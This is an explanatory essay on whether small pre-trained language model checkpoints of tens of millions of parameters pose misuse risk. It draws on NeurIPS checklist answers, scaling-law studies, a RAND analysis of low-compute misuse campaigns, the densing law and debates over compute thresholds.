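# Releasing Small Pre-trained Language Models: Do Checkpoints of a Few Tens of Millions of Parameters Pose a Misuse Risk?

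## What a small checkpoint is and how its risk comes into question

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the numbers in the model, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the next token. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A checkpoint is a saved file of those parameters, and anyone who has it can run the model or train it further. A small checkpoint has about 5 to 100 million parameters, while the largest open models have a trillion or more. Researchers routinely publish small checkpoints, and when they submit the work to a large conference, they have to answer a question about misuse.

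Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, had to answer the question of misuse risk for about 1,900 models at once. Their models range from 5.04 to 76.5 million parameters, and they put all the checkpoints online with the training records and the code. They needed the models only as data points.

### Why one study needs 1,900 models

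The study is about scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Laboratories use them to plan expensive training runs: they train cheap models, fit a curve and read off what a large model should achieve. The best-known formula comes from the Chinchilla study of 2022:

$$L(N,D) = AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The first term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, the second is the extra loss from training on too little text, and E is the minimum loss, which more parameters or text cannot lower. The formula has five unknown constants, and each finished training run gives one measurement.

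Many researchers train all their models at one fixed ratio, often 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of text grows in proportion to model size. The exponents for parameters and text are also close (about 0.34 and 0.28 in the Chinchilla study), so both penalties shrink almost in parallel and the fit cannot separate them. Kricheli and colleagues compared two remedies on five bodies of text. They trained one set of models at twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and for another set they crossed ten model sizes with twelve amounts of text. The crossed design gave better predictions for models outside the fit in 97.3% of comparisons.

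Only small models make this affordable. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model, is roughly

$$C = 6ND$$

or six operations for every parameter and every token: about two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model ten times as large therefore costs a hundred times as much. The whole set of training runs took about 3,600 hours of processor time on graphics chips, around two hours per model. With models a thousand times larger, the same design would cost about a million times more.

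### The authors' case for releasing them

Kricheli and colleagues briefly defend the release with three claims. They say that the training texts are all public and prefiltered, that the checkpoints are "too small for dual-use capabilities" (those useful for both legitimate and harmful ends), and that the code is for fitting scaling curves and is not serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its output to users.

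"Prefiltered" can mean two things. Quality filtering removes duplicates, spam and badly formed text, but it would keep a well-written manual on poisons. Hazard filtering removes text on a dangerous subject so that the model does not learn it.

The authors also call the checkpoints "diagnostic data points, not deployable models". They are a little inconsistent about how much risk remains. They write in one place that the checkpoints pose no dual-use risk and in another that the misuse risk is negligible, and they grant that better scaling laws might speed up AI development slightly.

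Three properties of these checkpoints matter for judging their risk. They are base models, trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions or refuse requests. They have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and the developers cannot recall them afterwards. Anyone can also fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose, including one the developers would dislike.

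### The question on the form

The three claims answer item 11 of a checklist that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, attaches to every paper. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wanted authors to think about the weaknesses and possible social harms of their work, and at least to document them. Safeguards did not yet have their own item, and in the version NeurIPS (2022) published a year later, they still appeared only as examples under a general question on negative social impact.

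NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) presented it as a guide to higher standards of conduct. Under the code, as printed in the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), researchers are to release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. By 2024 authors were answering a separate question on this subject in the conference's paper checklist. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review.

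In Item 11, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Those who answer "yes" should point to where the safeguards are described. "N/A" is a stronger claim here than on most forms, because the guidelines define it as "the paper poses no such risks". Authors may also answer "no" and explain why, which is not normally grounds for rejection. The answers are the authors' own assessment, which reviewers weigh as one factor among several. NeurIPS concedes that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for a good-faith effort.

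The question lists pre-trained language models in brackets as an example of high misuse risk but gives no size, so it is unclear how it applies to a small release. Read literally, it covers a model of 5 million parameters as well as one of 500 billion, and the authors must describe safeguards in either case. A looser reading, probably the more natural one, is that language models can carry high risk and authors should judge whether theirs does. Kricheli and colleagues answered "yes", but their central claim, that the models are too small to be dangerous, is a reason to answer "N/A".

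### How other authors answered

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* also answered "N/A" in 2025, on the grounds that its data and models were "small-scale enough" to carry no high risk.

So one paper uses this argument to justify a "yes", while *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* uses it to justify an "N/A". *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) also answers "yes" but describes no safeguard, saying only that the models are unlikely to do harm compared with the state of the art.

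Another answer does name a measure. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, a project similar in spirit to the scaling study, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) released 1,314 checkpoints of models with 130 to 169 million parameters. They answered "yes" because their documentation describes acceptable uses. Honest users can learn from the documentation what the researchers intend, but it does not stop anyone else who downloads the files from misusing them.

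In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) further trained public models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters to signal uncertainty. They answered "N/A" on safeguards, saying that the new checkpoints "do not warrant additional safeguards" because the originals were already public and the extra training was short. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information allow. It does not depend on size and would apply equally well to a large model if a similar one were already available. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) uses the same reasoning for altered versions of a public 410-million-parameter model.

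By contrast, *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) is an example of a "yes" where researchers restricted access. They released only the code and plan to open the checkpoints later to people who hold a health-data licence. The concern there is about a medical model and patient data, and has little to do with parameter counts.

A handful of answers is too few to establish how common each reason is, but they show that the ticked box gives almost no information and that one has to read the justification.

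### How small is small

Another weakness of the justifications is that "small" covers a wide range of sizes. Kricheli and colleagues call checkpoints of at most 76.5 million parameters "small-scale", and *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* uses the same word for models of 410 million, more than five times the size. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives "N/A" for models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, though the main reason there is that the largest learned only synthetic mathematics. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities call Monad, a model of 56 million parameters, "tiny". The largest model in the same family has 13.2 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token.

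Some familiar models give a sense of the distances:

| Parameters | Model |
|---|---|
| 5.04 million | Smallest model of Kricheli and colleagues |
| 14 million | Smallest of Pythia, a public family of models for research |
| 56 million | Monad, the smallest model in *It's All Training* |
| 76.5 million | Largest model of Kricheli and colleagues |
| 124 million | Smallest GPT-2 |
| 270 million | Gemma 3 270M, a current small model from Google |
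| 600 million | Qwen3-0.6B, a current small model from Alibaba |
| 1.55 billion | Largest GPT-2, which OpenAI held back at first over fears of misuse |
| 7 billion | Mistral-7B |
| 12 billion | Largest Pythia |

Even the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, is above the size range of a small checkpoint, and most models that people now call small language models are well above it.

Even within this range, a parameter count leaves out much about a model, including how many of the parameters its vocabulary takes up. Every language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kricheli and colleagues used a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and counted these rows in the total, so their 5.04-million-parameter model has room for at most 50 numbers per token, even if the rest of the network had no parameters. Monad has a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and stores 384 numbers for each, which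 takes up only about 3 million of its 56 million parameters.

The amount of training differs even more. The largest models in the scaling study were trained on at most about 535 million tokens of text, for three passes, while Monad was trained on 180 billion. By the formula above, Monad's training took on the order of a hundred times as much compute, although its file is smaller. (Some laws set their thresholds in compute.) Monad is also not a base model in the usual sense. Its training text consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers built from Wikipedia articles, so it learns to follow instructions without a separate stage of training. Monad and the models in the study may well all be "too small", but a finding about undertrained models does not automatically apply to a finished small assistant.

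### Misuse and accident

In these statements, "risk" covers both deliberate misuse and accidental harm. NeurIPS's guidance on social impact distinguishes harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. Somebody who uses a model to write disinformation or invent fake profiles is misusing it, while somebody who builds a weak model into a homework helper in good faith may do harm by accident. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 5 billion parameters only on elementary-school material. Asked about a famous thought experiment in physics, it answered that "Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces". That answer is harmless in a laboratory but could mislead a pupil.

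Small size lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk to honest users, because a model that writes poorly and knows little is a bad tool for fraud and also unreliable. The phrase "not deployable models" is a sensible warning to honest users, but it gives much less assurance about misuse, since a person with bad intentions may need only one narrow ability and may be willing to fine-tune the checkpoint to get it.

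## The view that models this small need no special safeguards

Many researchers who train small checkpoints think they should publish them like any other research file, with a licence and a description of the training, but without access controls or misuse tests. Few of them argue for this at length. Most give it a sentence or two on a conference form, and the more developed arguments come from people defending the release of much larger models. Put together, the case runs like this:

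1. Serious misuse of a language model takes knowledge and skill that models with tens of millions of parameters lack.
2. Anything harmful that such a model can do, larger models that anyone can download for free do better.
3. Precautions cost researchers time and make results harder to reproduce.
4. Therefore authors should publish small checkpoints plainly, without special safeguards.

Another premise of the argument, which most people would grant, is that a safeguard is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it creates. If small models can do no serious harm, a safeguard prevents none. If they can do a little, a person who cannot get the checkpoint will download a better model instead, so the safeguard still prevents almost nothing, and even a modest burden on researchers outweighs the benefit.

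### No risk, or no added risk

Some authors take the stronger view that small checkpoints carry no risk, as Kricheli and colleagues do in one of their two statements. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reaches the same conclusion, but more because of the models' training data than their size. *LangFlow* (2026), a paper on a new method of generating text, also answers "N/A" on safeguards. Its only reasons are that its models have 130 million parameters, that it tests them on standard benchmarks, and that it releases no "high-risk deployed model" or newly scraped data.

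The modest form of this view is that small checkpoints add no risk worth a safeguard. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, saying that their model brings no capabilities or risks "beyond those of existing open small-scale language models". They acknowledge that people can use text generators for disinformation, but consider this a problem of text generation in general and "not qualitatively new at this scale". Their models include some with 66 million parameters and others with more than 200 million, so only some are small in the sense used here. Li and colleagues make a weaker claim about their elementary-school model, which is not small in that sense. They say that its limited size and filtered training text make it less risky than general-purpose large models, but this comparison does not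 establish how much risk remains.

The modest form is much easier to defend. A single harmful use would refute the strong form, but the modest form still holds as long as some other free tool does the same job at least as well. Whether the modest form is true therefore depends on what other tools are available, and can change even if the model doesn't.

OpenAI treated small size as a reason to publish even when it was being cautious. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2, for fear of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", but published a much smaller one straight away. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) quotes that decision and sets out a case for releasing the large version too, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. OpenAI could not have pointed to a better free model of the same kind, so it had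 to rely on the small version's lack of ability. Authors releasing a small model today can make that argument and also point to better models that are already free.

### Why size seems to settle the matter

Defenders of the claim about knowledge and skill can point to how small models predict text. Michaelov and colleagues studied 1,418 saved models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and compared their predictions with three crude cues: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Except at the very start of training, these cues together explained at least half of the variation in every model's predictions, and up to 98% at their peak. All the models' predictions followed word frequency at first and longer sequences later, but those of the smaller models stayed closer to the simple counts.

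On this evidence, a small checkpoint is more like a table of common phrases than an expert adviser. However, the cues also explained at least half of the variation in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the small and large models differ in degree.

The fullest defence of the claim about better free models is EleutherAI's *why release a large language model*. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group started in 2020 by volunteers who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple such a model is to build. It also argued that the most dangerous actors would cause nearly all the harm and could pay for their own copy, so keeping the weights from everyone else would mostly hinder honest research.

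EleutherAI wrote this about a model more than a thousand times larger, and the reasoning seems stronger for small checkpoints. Kricheli and colleagues trained each of their models in a couple of hours, using public text and code that is now also public. Withholding one of those files would delay a determined misuser by an afternoon, but it would hinder a researcher trying to repeat the study much more, because the study needs the whole set. This difference is probably the defenders' best argument, although it applies less to a small model with very long training, such as Monad.

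EleutherAI would not release a model of a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. One of its reasons for releasing models is that safety researchers need large ones to study abilities that appear only at larger scales. That reason does not apply to small models, so the research value of small checkpoints needs its own evidence.

### What researchers have done with open small checkpoints

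Much of that evidence comes from the *Pythia* models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. For each version, they trained all eight models on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens per model. They saved each model 154 times: before training, at ten points in the first 512 steps, and then every thousand steps up to 143,000. The family later gained models of 14 and 31 million parameters, so three of its sizes now count as small.

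Because the order of the training text is known, anyone can match a change in a model's behaviour to the text it had just been trained on. Biderman and colleagues used this to study gender bias, in an experiment that would not have been possible with a finished model alone. They went back to a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of the text, and resumed training from there. They did this with models of four sizes, the smallest with 70 million parameters. On one of their two tests, the retrained models chose the stereotyped answer less often at every size.

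Another of their results shows the limits of small models as research subjects. After about 65,000 training steps, models of 2.8 billion parameters or more began to answer a question more or less accurately depending on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. Smaller models hardly showed the effect, so they were useful for comparison, but someone who studied only them would have missed it.

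van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, went further at the cheap end. They trained the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters nine more times each, with different random starting values and different orderings of the text, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. They meant these for researchers who cannot afford to train even a 410-million-parameter model.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss. van der Wal and colleagues tested whether smaller models could have helped to identify them. They used statistics of the parameters to summarise each run as a sequence of stages, and learned the stages from one model size at a time. Stages learned from the models of 31, 70 or 160 million parameters accounted for more than 95% of the variation in how well the 410-million runs ended, while those from the 14-million models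 accounted for only 18%. With ten runs and two failures, the result is only suggestive, and the method cannot yet give early warning because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Outsiders can test it on the same files.

Other groups have used the files to study questions the developers did not ask. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how models learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. It follows the attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on, through all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia. The small model served as a "model organism" for working out the method before applying it to a larger one. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) tracks when models learn to repeat earlier text word for word, at 18 points in training and at sizes from 14 million parameters up. The study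 by Michaelov and colleagues also relied on these checkpoints.

Two further resources are common in work at this scale. TinyStories, which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li published in 2023, is a collection of short stories that larger models wrote using words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories from it, which gives interpretability researchers small models with coherent output to study. The BabyLM challenge, which also began in 2023, asks entrants to train on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters while growing up, so that researchers can compare how models and children learn language. The challenge doesn't limit parameters, so not every entry is small.

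### Checking other people's results

Open weights also let researchers check published numbers. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare their method with *LangFlow*, but found that its way of measuring prediction error was sensitive to design choices. Because the 130-million-parameter checkpoint was public, they rescored it with their own formula. It got 32.2, against 22.1 for their model, where lower is better. Without the checkpoint, they would have had to trust the original number or retrain the model.

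A correction in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* shows how much such a check can matter. Konstantin Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on mathematics problems that each appeared with a correct and a wrong solution, then tested which one the models preferred. The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. The models passed this test 47% of the time when the wrong solutions followed one false rule and 79% of the time when they followed two, which looked like a growing preference for truth.

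Krestnikov then scored the same saved models against all the possible wrong solutions together. The correct solution received 47.9% of the probability with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The models had only spread the remaining probability over more wrong solutions, so each wrong solution became easier to outscore. Krestnikov corrected himself and withdrew the experiment as evidence for his original explanation, but an outsider could have made the same check only by using the saved models or training new ones.

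Some checks can be done without the weights, though. Kricheli and colleagues reanalysed ten public releases from nine earlier studies using only the recorded losses, and for the Chinchilla study they used points that other researchers had read off a published figure. For a study of scaling laws, a table of losses probably provides most of the immediate value. The checkpoints are useful for later questions, such as how well the models perform on practical tasks, which the study did not measure.

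### What precautions would cost

Advocates of open science have mostly directed the argument that restrictions hinder research at closed commercial models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), a group that includes people from Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, argue that several kinds of interpretability, security and safety research are impossible without weights. They add that companies undermine reproducibility when they retire a model, and that built-in safety measures can hinder legitimate work, such as simulations of online behavior that require a model to produce toxic speech. They also concede that many research questions require the training data as well as the weights.

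Stella Biderman complained in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models. She also cited Minerva, a mathematics model that Google did not release, so mathematicians could not use it and EleutherAI spent effort reproducing it. She sees openness as a safety measure in itself, because people who know a model's limits and biases can judge whether it suits their purpose.

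A light precaution on a small checkpoint is much less restrictive than keeping a commercial model closed, and nobody seems to have measured how much it burdens a research team. The burden surely depends on the precaution. A paragraph on acceptable use takes a few minutes to write, while an access form needs somebody to answer requests for years and would hinder studies that load hundreds of checkpoints automatically. If Kricheli and colleagues had spent one hour testing each of their models for misuse, they would have needed about a working year, although they could have tested only a few of the largest as a proxy for the rest. Premise 3 is therefore a good argument against access controls and testing every model, but a poor one against a page of documentation.

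### Where the argument could fail

Premise 1 depends on what models of this size know and can do, and it must hold both at release and after someone fine-tunes them for one narrow task. It also fails if parameter count is a poor guide to harm. Premise 2 requires a comparison with the models and tools a misuser already has. Premise 3 requires weighing the burden of precautions, including filtering training data and withholding serving code, against what they achieve and against the case for taking some care with every release. Even if all three premises hold for checkpoints of this size, the conclusion needs an upper size limit, which means deciding where to set the threshold for open release.

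## The view that size is a poor guide to harm

Other researchers doubt that small models are too weak to do serious harm. Models of a given size improve every year, so a parameter count that was reassuring in 2024 may not be in 2026. People have also already done damage with AI models that run on a home computer. Prateek Puri (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, makes this case at length in *Small models, big threats*. Puri argues that governments concentrate on models that need a great deal of compute and neglect those that need little.

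### How fast capable models shrink

Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The leaderboard scores each model on six tests (IFEval, BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro), which range from following instructions to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Puri averaged the six scores. To measure how large a model had to be at each date to pass a given average, Puri used the 25th percentile of size among the models that passed, so a quarter of them were smaller.

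The model size needed to average 35% on the leaderboard's tests fell roughly tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52%, so 35% was respectable. The size needed also fell for the other averages Puri tried, from 30% to 50%, and on each test separately. Puri concedes that a high score does not make a model useful, and that many people suspect developers of tuning their models to the tests.

### Campaigns on home hardware

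Puri then estimated the computing power that four kinds of attack would need, taking the scale of each from a real case.

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated scale |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Targeted phishing | Fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, which cost over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
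| Voice cloning | Phone scams in a relative's voice | A spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures | About 100,000 images |

Puri measured the computation needed to generate text, images and speech on a V100, an older data-centre chip from Nvidia. Dividing the total for a campaign by its duration gives the speed a chip must sustain. Puri repeated this calculation many times with different message lengths, model sizes and other inputs, then widened the range of results tenfold in both directions to allow for anything the simulation left out. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle a large part of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

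The disinformation campaign would involve at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, so the campaign would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a fifth of the compute that Kricheli and colleagues used to train their largest model. Over 15 days, that is about 110 billion operations a second, and a laptop's graphics chip can do trillions. This somewhat supports the defenders of small releases, because a propagandist with a laptop can already run one of the better free models they point to.

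Puri also considered whether regulators could lower their compute limits, and concluded that this would disrupt ordinary work. By Puri's estimate, predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, about as much as the largest of the simulated disinformation campaigns. Puri's claim that every legitimate task examined needs more compute than every campaign looks too strong, because one of those tasks, a day of call-centre transcription, takes no more than 10¹⁴ operations by Puri's estimate, while even the smallest campaign would need about 10¹⁶.

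The main limitation is that Puri simulated only the cost of these campaigns. Nobody read the posts or received the emails, so the study does not show whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri admits that models below 30 billion parameters may not yet be good enough to carry them out, but expects that they soon will be.

### What "small" means in Puri's paper

Puri classes models with up to 30 billion parameters as "low-compute". That limit is about 400 times the size of the largest model in the scaling study. The text generators in the simulations had between 2 and 30 billion parameters, so none of the results cover small checkpoints.

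The evidence on ability also comes from large models. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. Claude 3.5, a commercial model, wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a popular ranking. It is therefore plausible that these open models could write good phishing emails, but the ranking doesn't directly test that ability.

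Only one of Puri's examples, the audio model MelGAN, is clearly in or below the size range of a small checkpoint. It has fewer than 10 million parameters and is one of several light models used to generate a collection of synthetic speech that listeners recognised as fake only about 60% of the time. The DeepNude app was also built on a light model, pix2pix, which turns one kind of picture into another. Copies of the app still circulate, and Puri says they contribute to sexual extortion.

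These examples refute the claim that AI models with few parameters cannot contribute to serious harm, but they are weak evidence about language models. MelGAN turns a description of sound frequencies into audible speech, and a person or another system has to supply the words. DeepNude performs a single conversion on a picture. A language model that runs a scam, by contrast, has to keep its story consistent and respond to whatever the victim writes. The closest equivalent in text would be a small model trained for one harmful task.

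### From 7 billion to 70 million

The trend can be extrapolated to a model of 70 million parameters, though Puri does not claim that such a model is dangerous. Suppose that 7 billion parameters are enough for persuasive propaganda and that the necessary size falls tenfold a year. Then 700 million will be enough after one year and 70 million after two. After six years, 7,000 would be enough, which is less than one parameter for each token in Monad's vocabulary. The decline therefore has to stop somewhere, and the risk from small checkpoints depends heavily on whether it stops above or below 100 million.

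The best-known research on this trend supports Puri's rate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined the "capability density" of a model as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

A model's density is N̂(S)/N, where N is its actual number of parameters, S is its test score, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. A model with a density of 3 does as well as a reference model three times its size. To estimate N̂(S), two curves are fitted to a series of trained reference models, one from size to loss and another from loss to score. The curves are then read backwards, from a model's score to loss to size.

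Among 29 open base models released since February 2023, the highest density doubled about every three months. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B from four months earlier. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is a factor of about 11 a year, close to Puri's tenfold. The agreement is limited confirmation, because both estimates come from open models of the same period and partly from the same tests.

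The trend would extend to small checkpoints only if density rose equally at every size. Xiao and colleagues assume something like this in their core hypothesis, which is that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if they are built in the same way. Their data cannot confirm this for small models, because most of their reference models, which had between 5 million and 828 million parameters, did no better than random guessing on the tests. To connect loss with scores at all, they had to add better-trained models with half a billion parameters or more.

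Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, offers a rough check on the densing law. If the number of parameters needed to match it had halved every 3.5 months, a model with about 160 million parameters would have matched it by April 2025, which is within the period the team measured. By December 2026, fewer than 4 million would be enough. Models of about 135 million parameters perform far worse than Mistral-7B, as their scores below show. The densing law may well describe models with billions of parameters, but it does not hold for all sizes.

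### Why progress may be slower at the bottom

A possible reason is that many training improvements help mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they retrained models with and without the main innovations of those years, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

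Their scaling experiments are directly relevant because they used transformers, the standard type of language model, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. An older type of network needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The experiments measured compute at equal loss, which is not strictly comparable with a fall in parameters at equal test scores, and they did not test better training data. Even so, the results are a good reason not to apply a rate from models of several billion parameters to models of 20 million.

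*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and gives a simple way to think about it. Economists usually assume that ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help every run equally. In an extreme alternative,

$$\text{ability} = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

and once A exceeds T, further improvements do nothing for a run of that size. The paper also suggests why the pattern might change. Laboratories have been enlarging their training runs, so they may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs. If compute became scarce for a long time, they might find methods that get much more out of small ones.

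### What the smallest models score in 2026

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) compares several models of slightly more than 100 million parameters using the same test software. All of them are larger than a small checkpoint, so their scores probably overstate what one can do. The table shows three of the six tests and the average of all six, in per cent. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can identify what an ambiguous word refers to.

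| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 25 | 25 | 50 | about 29 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.4 | 30.3 | 50.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 39.7 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| L20-Edu-135M | 49.6 | 32.4 | 50.8 | 41.5 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 58.5 | 43.0 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

SmolLM2 beats guessing by about 20 points on average, twice the margin of GPT-2 from 2019. Most of that progress is on the easier tests, and every model is still close to chance on WinoGrande. L20-Edu-135M, the newest model in the table, comes from an ordinary project that used a single graphics chip, and it scores well below SmolLM2. Puri, and Xiao and colleagues, both tracked models near the front of the field, so their trends show what a skilled team can achieve at a given size. They reveal little about a checkpoint that somebody trained for two hours to get one point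 on a curve.

The smallest models score barely above chance on harder tests. *NRGPT* (2025) reports that a new design with 125 million parameters scored 29.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25%. The developers knew of no better result for a model of that size, but they advise taking it "with a grain of salt". *IronLLM* (2026) reports that most benchmarks are too hard to give stable measurements even at 600 million parameters. Its comparison, from September 2026, included other models with up to a billion parameters, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B and MiniCPM5-1B.

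Some developers are more optimistic about what small models can do. In *Monad* (2025), the page that accompanies its 56-million-parameter model, Pleias says that the model writes consistent English and does significantly better than chance on MMLU. *SYNTH*, the company's post on the training data, calls this "non-random performance", which is a fairly modest claim. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi goes further. Its white paper *The Missing Block in the AI Era* (2026), which reads as promotional, presents models of 90 million parameters as proof that AI can be this small without losing the intelligence that practical tasks need. However, TII trained each of these models for a specific domain, and the worry that size is a poor guide to harm is most credible for specialised models, since a model that does one job well can still fail a general benchmark.

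*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) offers the most useful update to the densing law by separating reasoning from knowledge. It tracks scores over time among open models of equal size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require a lot of reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while scores on SimpleQA, which tests isolated facts, rose by only 0.03 points a month.

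Li then tested 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on a new set of obscure factual questions. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.29 points a month. It rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models are better at reasoning than older ones of the same size but no better at recalling facts, because facts take up space. Li also notes that models such as SmolLM2-135M and the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 are missing from developers' published results on the harder tests because they score near random.

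The trend might therefore help a misuser who supplies the facts and needs only simple processing, but it would not help one who relies on the model for the facts. In either case, the trend is about future models, because a published checkpoint doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

A related argument concerns training compute, which some laws use instead of parameter counts. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order from 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, called such limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

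Hooker gives several reasons why a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Smaller models often beat larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Among models of up to 13 billion parameters, which the essay calls "small", the best leaderboard scores rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason step by step, look things up or choose the best of several answers. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques give a 5- to 20-fold gain, which the training compute does not reflect. Safety training can instead make one model much safer than another with almost the same compute.

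Compute thresholds can both overstate and understate risk. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained on biological sequences, and one protein model exceeded it sixfold without any obvious increase in risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticism and adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Fine-tuning would therefore barely raise a model's operation count, however much it changed what the model does.

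Supporters of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that better hardware and software will erode them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that compute should be a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, used alongside tests of ability and other tools. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, adds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first.

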